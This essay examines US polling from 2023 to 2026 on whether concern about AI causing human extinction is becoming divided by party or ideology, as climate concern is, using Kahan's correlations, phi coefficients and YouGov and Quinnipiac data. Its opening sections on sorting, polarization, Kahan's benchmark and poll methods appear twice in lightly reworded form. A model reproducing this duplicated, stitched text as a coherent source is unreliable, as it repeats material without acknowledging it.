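# AI risk, climate attitudes and party identity: the survey evidence from 2023 to 2026

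## What does it mean for a risk to be sorted by party, and how sorted is climate change?

AI catastrophe concern is worry that artificial intelligence could end humanity or cause harm on that scale. A person can have it without worrying about AI's effects on jobs, privacy or daily life, and vice versa. Since 2023, pollsters in the United States have measured it largely with extinction questions, which directly mention the end of the human race or a threat to human survival. Pollsters have asked about climate change for much longer, and few risks divide Americans so sharply by party. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026), 44% of adults worried "a great deal" about global warming or climate change in March 2026. Among Republicans the figure was 6%, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

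It is unclear whether worry about AI is becoming sorted by party, as worry about climate change has. Concern about AI catastrophe could be linked to party, with Democrats worrying more than Republicans or the reverse. It could also be linked to climate concern, with the people who fear a climate disaster also fearing an AI disaster. Neither link implies the other. Democrats and Republicans could worry equally about AI even if, within each party, the people who worried about climate change were also the ones who worried about AI. This could happen through a general worry factor, meaning that some people tend to report more worry than others about almost every risk.

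### Party gap, sorting and polarization

The party gap is the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans call something a serious threat, the party gap is 15 points. An ideology gap is the same subtraction for liberals and conservatives.

An attitude is sorted when it lines up with party or ideology, so that knowing one helps predict the other. Polarization is the movement of opinions toward opposite extremes. Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans rate their worry about some risk from 1 to 5, with 20 people from each party at every point. If people then trade ratings until the Democrats hold all the 5s and 4s and half of the 3s, the share of Democrats answering 4 or 5 rises from 40% to 80%, and the share of Republicans falls from 40% to zero. Opinion has sorted without polarizing, because there are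 still 40 people at each point. Opinion can also polarize without sorting, if everyone moves to 1 or 5 and each party splits evenly between them.

Political scientists have argued for two decades over whether Americans have polarized or sorted by party. In Stanford Magazine's *Polarization Is Not the Problem*, Morris Fiorina describes polarization as a bell curve turning into a U, and finds nothing like it in the public as a whole. In *Once More unto the Breach*, Fiorina (2024) plots answers to several standard policy questions, including ones on health insurance and military spending, and they cluster near the center in 2020 as they did in 1984. He thinks the parties have sorted instead. In a Hoover Institution essay, he writes that under sorting "the middle still exists, but it is not welcome in either party."

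Alan Abramowitz replied in *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013) that sorting and polarization are two sides of one phenomenon, and that the link between party and issue positions has strengthened among most of the public, not only activists. Mason (2015) takes a position between them, arguing that sorting has increased social polarization (hostility between the two camps) more than it has made people's positions extreme.

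By this argument, a growing party gap on AI would not by itself mean that anyone's views had hardened. How an issue gets sorted also matters. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* that the partisans who have polarized did so across whole domains of policy, not one issue at a time. If they are right, a new issue could become partisan once people start to associate it with, say, business regulation or the environment.

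Climate worry looks both sorted and polarized. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 44% of respondents worried a great deal, 22% a fair amount, 12% only a little and 23% not at all. This distribution is closer to a U shape than a bell curve, although four answer categories show its shape only roughly.

### How climate compares with other risks

A risk can be more or less sorted by party, and a correlation measures how much. The correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together across people. An r of 0 means no linear relation.

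The most useful benchmark is Yale researcher Dan Kahan's *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, which compares nine risks in one nationally representative survey of about 1,800 Americans from April and May 2014. Respondents rated how much risk each posed "to human health, safety, or prosperity" on an eight-point scale from none at all to extremely high. Kahan combined their answers on party and ideology into a single left-right scale and correlated it with each rating.

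The correlation for global warming was −0.65. The minus sign means that perceived risk fell as people's outlook moved to the right. The correlation was −0.55 for private gun possession and −0.50 for fracking. The other six were within 0.11 of zero: genetically modified food, radio waves from cell phones, nanotechnology, artificial food colorings, artificial sweeteners, and the magnetic fields of power lines.

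Kahan (2015), *Climate-Science Communication and The Measurement Problem*, compares the −0.65 correlation with the correlation between party identification and liberal-conservative ideology, which was 0.64 among the same respondents. So a person's rating of the risk from global warming predicted their politics about as well as their party predicted their ideology. Adding the warming question to the party and ideology questions gave Kahan a more reliable measure of political outlook than those two questions alone.

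A single question about "risk" is vague, but people's answers to it closely track their answers to more specific climate questions. In an earlier post (2011) for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan reported that the risk rating correlates at between 0.75 and 0.87 with questions such as whether temperatures are rising and whether humans are the cause. He takes this to mean that most people have one general feeling about climate change, for or against, which shapes their answers to specific questions. A scale built from several questions is still better, because the random noise in each one partly cancels out.

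Kahan argues that the public has split over facts on far fewer issues than it could have. By that reckoning, a new technology should start out unsorted by party, and a party divide over it would be surprising. He chose the nine risks in his comparison himself, so the six-to-three count is an illustration, not an estimate of the base rate. The nine did not include AI.

A near-zero correlation between politics and perceived risk can mean different things. People of all politics may agree about pasteurized milk because they have absorbed what scientists know. But Kahan reports that more than 75% of Americans say they know little or nothing about nanotechnology. Their answers about it don't line up with party, but that may be because many of them don't have much of an opinion. When few people have thought about a risk, a near-zero correlation is weak evidence about whether opinion will divide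 by party once they do.

The climate figure also gives a rough way to relate the two claims about AI. If political outlook were the only thing connecting AI concern with climate concern, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with outlook. For example, if AI concern correlated with outlook at −0.10, its expected correlation with climate concern would be 0.10 × 0.65, or about 0.07. A much larger correlation would have to come partly from something other than party.

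### What polls can and cannot show

Most of the evidence from 2026 is percentages by party. Pollsters publish these in crosstabs, which are tables that break down a poll's answers by group. Readers can draw wrong conclusions from crosstabs in several ways.

Sampling error is larger for a party than for the whole sample, and larger still for the difference between two parties. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points overall, 2.7 for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats. The margin on the gap between the parties is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two party margins, here about 3.7 points. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 2026) covers only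 930 registered voters. Its margin is 5 points for each party, about 7 for the gap, and 9 for the 123 liberal and moderate Republicans. A 50-point gap is far larger than any of these margins, but a 5-point gap in a survey of that size could easily be sampling error.

How a pollster finds respondents also matters. Pew recruits its panel by mailing invitations to randomly drawn addresses. Yale and George Mason use a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, lending computers to members who lack them. Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,000 adults. YouGov instead uses a panel of people who signed themselves up, and weights them by age, race, education, past vote and other traits to match the country. Its margin of error is accurate only if the weights correct for whatever makes volunteers unusual. A weakness of random panels is that few of the people first contacted end up responding. In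 Pew's March survey, 87% of the invited panelists answered, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it, was 3%.

Pollsters also define partisans differently. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as part of that party, so its two groups include 94% of adults. YouGov and Gallup report independents separately, so their Democrats and Republicans exclude leaners and are usually more divided. This alone can make two pollsters' party gaps differ by a few points.

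Wording can change a gap far more than any of these. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 84% of liberal Democrats and 11% of conservative Republicans said global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. In the same survey, 95% of liberal Democrats and 85% of conservative Republicans supported federal money to help farmers store more carbon in the soil. Kahan argues that if answers to an item don't track the general risk rating, the item is measuring something other than climate attitudes, and often just noise from people with no formed opinion. He is right that support for soil funding doesn't measure climate worry, but treating the answers as noise seems too strict to me, since a conservative can sincerely want the farm money.

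## What does it mean for a risk to be sorted by party, and how sorted is climate change?

AI catastrophe concern is worry that artificial intelligence could end humanity or cause harm on that scale. A person can have it without worrying about AI's effects on jobs, privacy or daily life, and the reverse is also true. Since 2023, pollsters in the United States have measured it largely with extinction questions, which directly mention the end of the human race or a threat to human survival. Pollsters have asked about climate change for much longer, and few risks divide Americans by party so sharply. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026), 44% of adults worried "a great deal" about global warming or climate change in March 2026. Among Republicans the figure was 6%, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

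Worry about AI may or may not be going the same way, and two claims about it are easy to confuse. The first is that concern about AI catastrophe varies with party, so that Democrats worry more than Republicans or the reverse. The second is that it is linked to concern about climate change, so that people who fear a climate disaster also fear an AI disaster. Democrats and Republicans could worry equally about AI even if, within each party, the people who worried about climate change also worried about AI. That could happen if there is a general worry factor, meaning that some people tend to report more worry than others about almost every risk.

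### Party gap, sorting and polarization

The party gap is the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans call something a serious threat, the party gap is 15 points. An ideology gap is the same subtraction for liberals and conservatives.

Sorting happens when an attitude lines up with party or ideology, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. Polarization is the movement of opinions toward opposite extremes. Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans rate their worry about some risk from 1 to 5, with 20 people from each party at every point. If people then trade places until the Democrats hold all the 5s and 4s and half of the 3s, the share of Democrats answering 4 or 5 rises from 40% to 80%, and the share of Republicans falls from 40% to zero. This is sorting without polarization, because there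 are still 40 people at each point. Polarization can also happen without sorting, if everyone moves to 1 or 5 and each party splits evenly between them.

Political scientists have argued for more than two decades over how much polarization and how much sorting has happened in the United States. Morris Fiorina, in Stanford Magazine's *Polarization Is Not the Problem*, describes polarization as a bell curve turning into a U, and finds nothing like it in the public as a whole. In *Once More unto the Breach*, Fiorina (2024) plots answers to several standard policy questions, on insurance and the military among others, which cluster near the center in 2020 as they did in 1984. In his view, the parties have sorted instead. He adds in an essay for the Hoover Institution that under sorting "the middle still exists, but it is not welcome in either party."

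Alan Abramowitz replied in The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013) that sorting and polarization are aspects of the same phenomenon, and that party and issue positions have become more closely linked among most of the public, not only activists. Mason (2015) argues that sorting has increased social polarization, roughly the hostility between the two camps, more than it has made people's positions extreme.

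The argument matters for AI because a growing party gap would not by itself mean that anyone's views had hardened. How an issue becomes sorted also matters. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that the partisans who have polarized did so across whole domains of policy, not one issue at a time. If they are right, a new issue could become sorted by party once people start to associate it with an already sorted domain, such as business regulation or the environment.

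Climate worry looks both sorted and polarized. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 44% of respondents worried a great deal, 22% a fair amount, 12% only a little and 23% not at all. This distribution is closer to a U shape than a bell curve, although four answer categories show its shape only roughly.

### How climate compares with other risks

A risk can be more or less sorted by party, and a correlation, written r, measures how much. It describes how closely two measures move together across people, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

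The most useful benchmark comes from Yale researcher Dan Kahan's *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, which compares nine risks in one nationally representative survey of about 1,800 Americans from April and May 2014. Respondents rated how much risk each posed "to human health, safety, or prosperity" on an eight-point scale from none at all to extremely high. Kahan combined their answers on party and ideology into a single left-right scale and correlated it with each rating.

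For global warming the correlation was −0.65. The minus sign means that people further to the right perceived less risk. The correlation was −0.55 for private gun possession and −0.50 for fracking. It was within 0.11 of zero for the other six risks: genetically modified food, radio waves from cell phones, nanotechnology, artificial food colorings, artificial sweeteners, and the magnetic fields of power lines.

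The −0.65 correlation between people's politics and their rating of the risk from global warming is about as strong as the correlation between party identification and liberal-conservative ideology, which was 0.64 among the same respondents. Kahan (2015) made this comparison in *Climate-Science Communication and The Measurement Problem*. He also found that adding the warming question to the party and ideology questions gave a more reliable measure of political outlook than those two questions alone.

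Kahan defended the use of a single vague question about "risk" in an earlier post for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2011). He reported that the rating correlates at between 0.75 and 0.87 with answers to more specific climate questions, such as whether temperatures are rising and whether humans are the cause. He takes this to mean that most people have one general feeling about climate change, for or against, which shapes their answers to specific questions. A scale built from several questions is still better, because the random noise in each one partly cancels out.

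Kahan argues more broadly that the public splits over the facts on far fewer issues than those on which it could have split but did not. If so, a new technology should start out unsorted by party. But he chose the nine risks himself, so the six-out-of-nine result illustrates his argument and can't be used to estimate how often such splits occur. The nine risks did not include AI.

A correlation near zero can also mean different things. People of all politics may agree about a risk because they have picked up what scientists know about it, or they may not have formed much of an opinion. Nanotechnology may be an example of the second. Kahan reports that more than 75% of Americans say they know little or nothing about it, and their answers don't line up with party. A near-zero correlation on a risk that few people have thought about is weak evidence of what will happen once they do.

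The climate figure also gives a rough way to relate the two claims about AI. If political outlook were the only link between AI concern and climate concern, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with outlook. For example, if AI concern correlated with outlook at −0.10, its expected correlation with climate concern would be 0.10 × 0.65, or about 0.07. A much larger correlation would mean that something besides political outlook also links the two concerns.

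### What polls can and cannot show

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes as percentages by party, which pollsters publish in crosstabs, tables that break down a poll's answers by group. Conclusions drawn from crosstabs can be wrong for several reasons.

Sampling error is larger for a party than for the whole sample, and larger still for the difference between two parties. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points overall, 2.7 for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats. The margin for the gap between the parties is the square root of the sum of the squares of their two margins, here about 3.7 points. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 2026) covers 930 registered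 voters, with a margin of 5 points for each party and so about 7 for the gap. For the 123 liberal and moderate Republicans in it, the margin is 9. A 50-point gap between the parties is far larger than these margins, but a 5-point gap in a survey of 930 people could easily be due to sampling error.

How pollsters find respondents also matters. Pew recruits its panel by mailing invitations to randomly drawn addresses. Yale and George Mason use a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, lending computers to members who lack them, and Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,000 adults. YouGov's *Environment and Climate Change* (2026) uses an opt-in panel, whose members signed up themselves, and weights respondents by age, race, education, past vote and other traits to match the country. Its margin of error depends on the assumption that the weights have removed whatever makes volunteers unusual.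 Random panels have a different weakness, which is that few of the people invited to join end up taking part. In Pew's March survey, 87% of the invited panelists answered, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it, was 3%.

Pollsters also define partisans differently. Pew groups independents who lean toward a party with that party's supporters, so its two groups include 94% of adults. YouGov and Gallup report independents separately, so their Democrats and Republicans exclude leaners and are usually more divided. This alone can make two pollsters' partisan gaps differ by a few points.

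Wording can change a gap far more. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 84% of liberal Democrats and 11% of conservative Republicans thought global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. In the same survey, 95% of liberal Democrats and 85% of conservative Republicans favored federal money to help farmers store more carbon in the soil. Kahan argues that when answers to an item like this don't track the general risk rating, the item is measuring something other than climate attitudes, often just noise from people with no formed opinion. He is probably too strict about the respondents, since a conservative can sincerely support the farm money, but he is right that support for soil funding doesn't measure worry about climate change.

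A single poll can't show whether people choose a party that fits their opinions or adopt the opinions of their party. Fiorina cites research from 2016 in which some voters first picked a candidate and then adopted that candidate's positions, so a party gap may come from both. Separate party breakdowns for climate change and AI also can't show whether the same people worry about both. If 60% of Democrats worry about climate change and 60% worry about AI, anywhere from 20% to 60% could worry about both. To find out, a pollster has to ask the same respondents both questions and compare each person's answers.

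### From a party gap to a correlation

Kahan's −0.65 and a party gap of so many points are in different units. The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, puts them in the same one. For two groups of equal size,

phi = (p1 − p2) / (2 × √(p(1 − p))),

where p1 and p2 are the shares of each group giving the answer and p is the mean of the two shares. This is an ordinary correlation, the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Code Democrats as 1 and Republicans as 0, and do the same for yes and no. With equal groups the covariance is (p1 − p2)/4, the standard deviation of party is 1/2, and the standard deviation of the answer is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing gives the formula.

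In June 2026, 87% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans told YouGov that the world's climate is changing as a result of human activity. The gap is 0.57 and the mean share, p, is 0.585, so phi is 0.57 / (2√(p(1 − p))) = 0.57 / 0.985, or 0.58.

Phi is nearly equal to the gap when the mean share is near 50%, but it is larger when an answer is rare. For example, 55% against 45% gives a phi of 0.10, while 12% against 2%, also ten points apart, gives 0.20.

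Phi from a crosstab differs from Kahan's r in two ways, one that raises it and one that lowers it. Leaving out independents raises it. Independents fell between the two parties on YouGov's question, at 60%, and if Democrats, independents and Republicans each made up a third of the sample, the correlation across all three would be about 0.47. Reducing a long scale to yes or no lowers phi, because it loses the difference between mild and severe worry. If two measures follow bell curves and each is cut at its midpoint, a correlation of 0.65 shrinks to (2/π) × arcsin(0.65), or about 0.45.

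In Kahan's survey, 75% of respondents to the left of the average believed that humans are the main cause of global warming, against 22% of those to the right. That gives a phi of 0.53, while risk ratings from the same sample gave an r with an absolute value of 0.65. AI questions should therefore be compared with climate questions that use the same answer format, whether yes-or-no or a long scale.

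### The climate party gap in 2026

Kennedy and Pula found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans believe in human-caused warming. That gives a phi of 0.54, on a question worded almost exactly like the one Kahan used in 2014. The groups differ a little (Kennedy and Pula compare parties, including leaners, while Kahan compared people left and right of the average), but nothing here suggests that climate has become less sorted since. Pew's gap on the question was 46 points in 2016 and is 54 now. The gap on Gallup's version was 20 points in 2001, before the parties moved apart.

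The table gives the main results, with phi calculated from each pair of shares. The "very big problem" row comes from a separate April survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026).

| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is due more to human pollution than to natural changes | Gallup | 90% | 28% | 62 | 0.63 |
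| Climate is changing because of human activity | YouGov | 87% | 30% | 57 | 0.58 |
| Federal government does too little on climate | Kennedy and Pula | 87% | 31% | 56 | 0.57 |
| Warming will threaten my way of life | Gallup | 68% | 12% | 56 | 0.57 |
| Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | Kennedy and Pula | 75% | 21% | 54 | 0.54 |
| I will see catastrophic impacts in my lifetime | YouGov | 71% | 21% | 50 | 0.50 |
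| Climate change is a very big problem for the country | Pew Research Center | 63% | 14% | 49 | 0.50 |
| It is harming people in the U.S. a great deal or quite a bit | Kennedy and Pula | 68% | 22% | 46 | 0.46 |
| It is very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction | YouGov | 33% | 16% | 17 | 0.20 |

Gallup's gap on the cause of warming is the widest, probably in part because nearly everyone picked one of its two explanations, while 17% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. By comparison, 85% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans call the affordability of health care a very big problem in Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026). That 25-point gap is about half the gap for climate change on the same question.

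Views on climate change vary within each party. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 36% of liberal and moderate Republicans wanted global warming to be a high priority, more than three times the share of conservative Republicans. Among Democrats, the figure was 70% for moderates and conservatives and 84% for liberals. Pew found that 39% of Republicans under 30 accept human-caused warming, compared with 8% of those 65 and older. Republicans also worry more about polluted drinking water than about climate change. In the March Gallup survey, 38% worried a great deal about the former and 6% about the latter (UPI, 2026).

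The last row of the table differs from the others and may be the most useful for AI. Democrats almost unanimously accept human-caused warming, but most do not expect it to end the human race, and the party gap drops from 57 points on the first question to 17 on the second. With 395 Democrats and 309 Republicans in the sample, the true gap on extinction could be anywhere from about 8 to about 26 points, but even 26 is less than half the gap on the cause of warming. If a poll finds a small party gap on whether AI could wipe out humanity, the fair comparison is with the 17-point gap. Compared with the 57-point gap, AI would look unlike climate change partly because the two questions are different.

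## Are people on the left now more worried that AI could end humanity?

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth." The national results have hardly changed, but liberals' answers have. In 2023 liberals were about as worried as conservatives, but by September 2026 they were much more worried.

### The national trend

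In a survey of 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% among 1,989 adults surveyed on November 20 (YouGov, 2023). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in a late June survey of 1,112 adult citizens (YouGov, 2025). In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, 2026, it was 45% (YouGov, 2026).

Sampling error could explain most of these changes. A YouGov survey of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, so two surveys have to differ by nearly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise from March to June 2025 is barely that large. The share changed by one point between April 2023 and April 2026.

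The full range of answers is also similar across the years:

| Survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not very concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 11% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

More people were unsure in 2026 than in 2023. Among those who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% that November and 54% in spring 2026.

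National opinion about AI extinction had not polarized by spring 2026. That spring, 34% of people chose one of the two end categories when asked about it, and 49% chose one of the two in the middle. In Gallup's 2026 climate poll, by contrast, 67% chose an end category, saying they worried either a great deal or not at all.

### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, a change too small to distinguish from no change. Liberals went from being 3 points less likely than conservatives to be concerned to 17 points more likely, almost entirely because their own concern rose.

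The phi coefficient, which turns a gap between two groups into a correlation, was

(0.42 − 0.45) / (2 × √(0.435 × 0.565)) = −0.03

in 2023 and

(0.61 − 0.44) / (2 × √(0.525 × 0.475)) = 0.17

in September 2026. This leaves out moderates, which raises the result, just as leaving out independents does in a party comparison. If moderates made up a third of the sample and fell halfway between the other two groups, the correlation across everyone would be about 0.14.

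The 2023 figures probably come from the November survey, because its national figure of 43% lies between the 42% for liberals and the 45% for conservatives. The national figure in April was 46%, so if the figures came from that survey, moderates and people who gave no ideology would have had to worry more than either group. Other evidence from 2023 suggests that AI risk had not yet divided people politically. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, polled 2,444 adults that April and found that support for a pause on some AI research did not vary with political identity.

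The 2026 gap is probably not due to chance. If the September survey had about 1,100 respondents, like YouGov's other recent AI polls, including about 300 liberals and 350 conservatives, the margin of error would be about 7 points for each group and about 10 for the gap between them. The true gap would then lie between 7 and 27 points. These margins allow for weighting, which in the spring survey raised the overall margin from 3.0 points, the figure for a simple random sample of the same size, to 3.8. If the 2023 figures do come from the November survey, the margin on the 20-point swing is about 12, so a real change is likely, but its size is uncertain.

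The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than 17 points. Pollsters that ask dozens of questions tend to write about the ones that moved most, and some of the largest movements are partly chance. When such a question is asked again, the result is more likely to be below the headline figure than above it.

YouGov also interviewed different people in the two years, so the figures can't show that individual liberals became more worried. Changes in who calls themselves liberal could explain some of the rise, but not plausibly most of it. If concern among existing liberals had stayed at 42%, newcomers would have to make up about a third of all liberals in 2026, and every one of them would have to be concerned about extinction, to bring the total to 61%.

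### When the gap opened

In the spring 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The gap between the parties was 4 points (phi = 0.04). With 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans in the sample, its margin of error is about 10 points, so the true gap could have been zero. The gap by 2024 vote was similar, with 52% of Harris voters and 47% of Trump voters concerned.

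Even the 4-point gap comes mostly from a difference in how many people had no opinion. Among Republicans, 17% were not sure, compared with 12% of Democrats. Almost equal shares were not concerned (35% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats). Among people who gave an opinion, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned.

Concern differed more by education than by party. Among people with an opinion, 59% of those without a college degree were concerned, compared with 47% of graduates. Independents were less concerned than Democrats or Republicans and more likely to answer "not sure" (22%).

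There was almost no party gap in early April and a 17-point ideology gap in September. Liberals may have become more worried over the summer, which is the simplest explanation, but the spring figures are by party and the September figures are by ideology, and many Democrats are moderates. In the Yale and George Mason climate survey, liberal Democrats were 14 points more likely than other Democrats to want global warming to be a high priority. If half of Democrats are liberals and the same gap existed on AI extinction, then about 59% of liberal Democrats were already concerned in April, which is close to the September figure for liberals.

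The national figures are weak evidence against this. Liberals make up a bit more than a quarter of adults, so if the share among liberals had risen from 42% to 59% by April and nobody else had changed, the national share should have risen by about 5 points since November 2023. It rose by 2, but a 3-point difference is within the margin of error. The difference between the 4-point gap in spring and the 17-point gap in September also has a margin of error of about 14 points, so these two surveys aren't enough to tell when the gap opened.

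A party gap existed by September on a broader question about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21. The question doesn't mention extinction, so it can't directly confirm the ideology gap, but the result makes it less likely that the gap is a fluke of one survey or appears only when people are grouped by ideology.

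One possible reason only liberals became more worried is that they find the people giving the warnings more persuasive. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tried telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

### Other extinction questions

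Polls that use other wording give very different totals, and only some of them allow a comparison between the parties.

From February 18 to March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Overall, 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, a gap of 9 points (phi = 0.09). If each party made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, so Democrats probably were more worried. The party gap on AI a month later was 4 points, but the difference between the two gaps is well within sampling error.

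Anyone who worries that AI will end humanity should also worry that a technology will, yet fewer people were concerned about technology in general (41%) than about AI (45%). Among Republicans the difference was 11 points, 37% for any technology and 48% for AI. The samples were different, but 11 points is slightly more than the margin of error of about 9. Concern was probably higher for AI because naming it brings a particular danger to mind, while "a technology" leaves people to think of one themselves. The effect seems to have been stronger for Republicans, which would make a question about technology in general a poor guide to the party gap on AI.

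YouGov (2025), polling for Yahoo, asked 1,770 adults between October 23 and 27, 2025, how likely several predictions about AI were to come true at some point. For "AI will destroy humanity," 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. This total is not directly comparable with the 45% who were concerned in spring 2026, because the Yahoo question had no "not sure" option. Excluding people who were not sure, the spring figure is 54%.

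That doesn't mean half the country has a settled belief that AI will destroy humanity. In the same set of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. The two predictions are hard to reconcile, but at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. Without a "not sure" option, people may answer "somewhat likely" to any prediction that sounds possible.

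The Argument, a magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, and 25% considered extinction caused by AI likely, about half the share in the Yahoo poll. The gap is more likely due to differences in format and in who took part than to a real fall over seven months, since YouGov's series hardly moved. Only 6% of the voters ranked AI among their top two issues, so many of those who consider extinction likely don't treat AI as a leading political concern.

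In the 2025 Yahoo survey, 51% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats expected AI's effect on humanity as a whole to be mostly negative. The 6-point difference is within the margin of error of about 8 points, but it runs in the opposite direction to the ideology gap of September 2026. If opinion on extinction followed the same pattern, people on the left became more worried than people on the right after October 2025.

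### The Quinnipiac question

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Unlike YouGov, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) dialed random landline and cell phone numbers in the contiguous United States. Live interviewers spoke to 1,316 adults in English or Spanish from May 14 to 18, 2026. The margin of error was 3.4 points, including an allowance for the survey's design. Respondents said whether they considered themselves "a Republican, a Democrat, an Independent, or what," so most people who only lean toward a party probably counted as independents, as they do at YouGov.

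Quinnipiac's figure may be higher than YouGov's partly because only about 2% of people gave Quinnipiac no answer, while 18% chose "not sure" in YouGov's spring survey. But without the unsure, YouGov's figure is still about 20 points lower. Quinnipiac's poll also came later, after what it calls recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but timing can't explain much of the difference. In YouGov's September survey, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, so unless moderates were far more worried than both, the national share was well below Quinnipiac's 73%.

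That leaves the wording and the method of interviewing. "Could potentially threaten" human survival is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end" of the human race. A person can believe that AI might become a threat and that people would deal with it. The Quinnipiac question also allows for different kinds of danger. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or governments with powerful tools rather than AI acting on its own.

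The 73% figure covers all adults, so it doesn't by itself show a party gap. It does show that worry about human survival extends beyond the left, because liberals are a minority of adults and, even if all of them were concerned, most of the 73% would have to be other people. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports similar concern in another September poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

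Questions that force people to choose between dangers are harder to compare with these. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change. Someone who fears AI but fears three other things more would leave it out, so a low share for AI would not mean that few people worry about it.

### How the gap compares with climate change

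The best climate comparison is YouGov's June 2026 question on whether climate change is likely to cause human extinction. The table compares it with the YouGov questions on AI and technology that have a political breakdown.

| Question | Date | Group on the left | Group on the right | Gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned AI will end the human race | 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 | −0.03 |
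| Concerned a technology will end the human race | February–March 2026 | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 | 0.09 |
| Concerned AI will end the human race | March–April 2026 | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans | 4 | 0.04 |
| Climate change is likely to cause human extinction | June 2026 | 33% of Democrats | 16% of Republicans | 17 | 0.20 |
| Concerned AI will end the human race | September 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 | 0.17 |

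In September, the political gap in worry about extinction from AI was the same size as the gap in worry about extinction from climate change in June. The gap on AI has grown a lot since 2023, when there was almost none.

Views on AI extinction are probably still less politically divided than views on climate extinction, for two reasons. First, the AI gap is between liberals and conservatives, while the climate gap is between Democrats and Republicans. Party groups include moderates, so comparing liberals with conservatives on climate extinction would probably show a gap wider than 17 points. Second, the only party gap measured on the AI question, in the spring, was 4 points. If the party gap in September was still smaller than the ideology gap, as seems likely, AI was less divisive than climate when both are compared by party.

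The other climate questions are much more divided. The phi on whether human activity is changing the climate is 0.58, more than three times the September figure for AI, and no AI extinction question has come close to it.

Attitudes to AI risk and climate differ more on the right. In September, 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, and in spring, 48% of Republicans and 47% of Trump voters were. No more than 31% of Republicans agreed with any of the nine climate questions compared earlier, including whether human activity is changing the climate.

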